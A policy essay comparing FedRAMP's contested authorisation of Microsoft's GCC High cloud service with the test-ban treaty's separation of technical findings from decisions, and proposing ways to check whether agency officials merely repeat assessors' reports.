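FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. They started with email and never got the detail they had asked for. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours on GCC High, and FedRAMP ended the review. Microsoft and the Justice Department's chief information officer objected, and a new director restarted the review in 2024. The new team reviewed only two of GCC High's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall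 security posture".

FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning agencies about unknown risks. Its team said one reason was that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product. Those agencies had adopted it partly because they were reassured by its listing on the marketplace before it was fully authorised.

Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says that it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams FedRAMP requested. The Justice Department had also done its own evaluation, so its approval was not a mere formality. But Microsoft chose and paid the outside assessors. According to a former reviewer, two assessment firms privately told FedRAMP that they had struggled to get the information they needed. One of the firms, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could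 not fully examine.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have the information to judge for themselves whether a service is secure enough, not to decide that for them. The test-ban treaty divides responsibility in the same way. Eric Mill, a former GSA official, objected that the public expects more of FedRAMP than paperwork. His objection is strong if agencies can't make the judgment themselves.

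### Four devices for keeping the roles apart

The two systems use similar devices:

| Device | Test-ban treaty | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies | The data centre analyses signals; states judge | The assessor tests; FedRAMP reviews the evidence; the agency decides |
| Reserved powers | Only states determine whether an event was a nuclear explosion | FedRAMP can't decide for an agency's official |
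| Named decision-makers | Each state for its own judgement; the Executive Council for inspections, once it exists | The authorizing official, who signs a letter |
| Labels that state their limits | "Consistent with a man-made explosion" | Classes that show the depth of information |

Naming the decision-maker is probably the most useful of these devices for someone who wants to challenge a result. A signed letter shows who accepted the risk, whereas nobody had disclosed who would sit on the expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Labels seem to be the weakest device, at least when somebody profits from a misunderstanding. A cloud provider has an incentive to let customers read too much into "certified", whereas no one sells a product based on a seismic bulletin.

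Many governments have seismologists who can check the CTBTO's work against the raw data, but ProPublica found that federal agencies often lack the staff to review a cloud service thoroughly. ProPublica also reported that FedRAMP was down to about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million.

### Delay, deadlock and officials who only repeat the report

Separating the finding from the decision takes time. The CTBTO's analysts needed about two days to produce their bulletin on the 2017 test, which is quick enough for diplomacy. FedRAMP's review of GCC High took nearly five years. The delay did not keep the product out of use, because agencies could adopt it before the review was finished, and they bore whatever risk it carried.

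A second body can also block a decision by doing nothing. The test-ban treaty's inspections depend on ratifications that may never come. *FedRAMP Proposes Program Certification Framework for Cloud Providers* (Jamison, 2026) describes providers whose applications stalled, however good their security, because they had lost their agency sponsor or never found one. FedRAMP opened temporary routes for some of them in August 2026.

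The harm is hardest to see when the official approves whatever the technical body reports. FedRAMP's staff spent 480 hours on GCC High, which is twelve weeks of full-time work for one person. An agency official responsible for dozens of products can't repeat that for each, and FedRAMP exists so that nobody has to. Relying on the assessor's tests is therefore sensible. It becomes a problem if the official, tempted by the assessor's recommendation, also lets the assessor decide whether the agency should accept the risk, and signs without making that judgement.

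A high approval rate doesn't prove that officials are just passing on the assessor's report, because providers with weak products may drop out before anyone has to refuse them. The letters would be better evidence. Somebody has probably thought about the agency's use of the service if the letter names the data the agency will put in it, the worst weaknesses the assessor found and the reason for accepting them, but the official has probably just passed on the report if the same wording would fit any product in the marketplace. An agency could check by covering the product names on twenty of its letters and asking its own staff to match each letter to its product.
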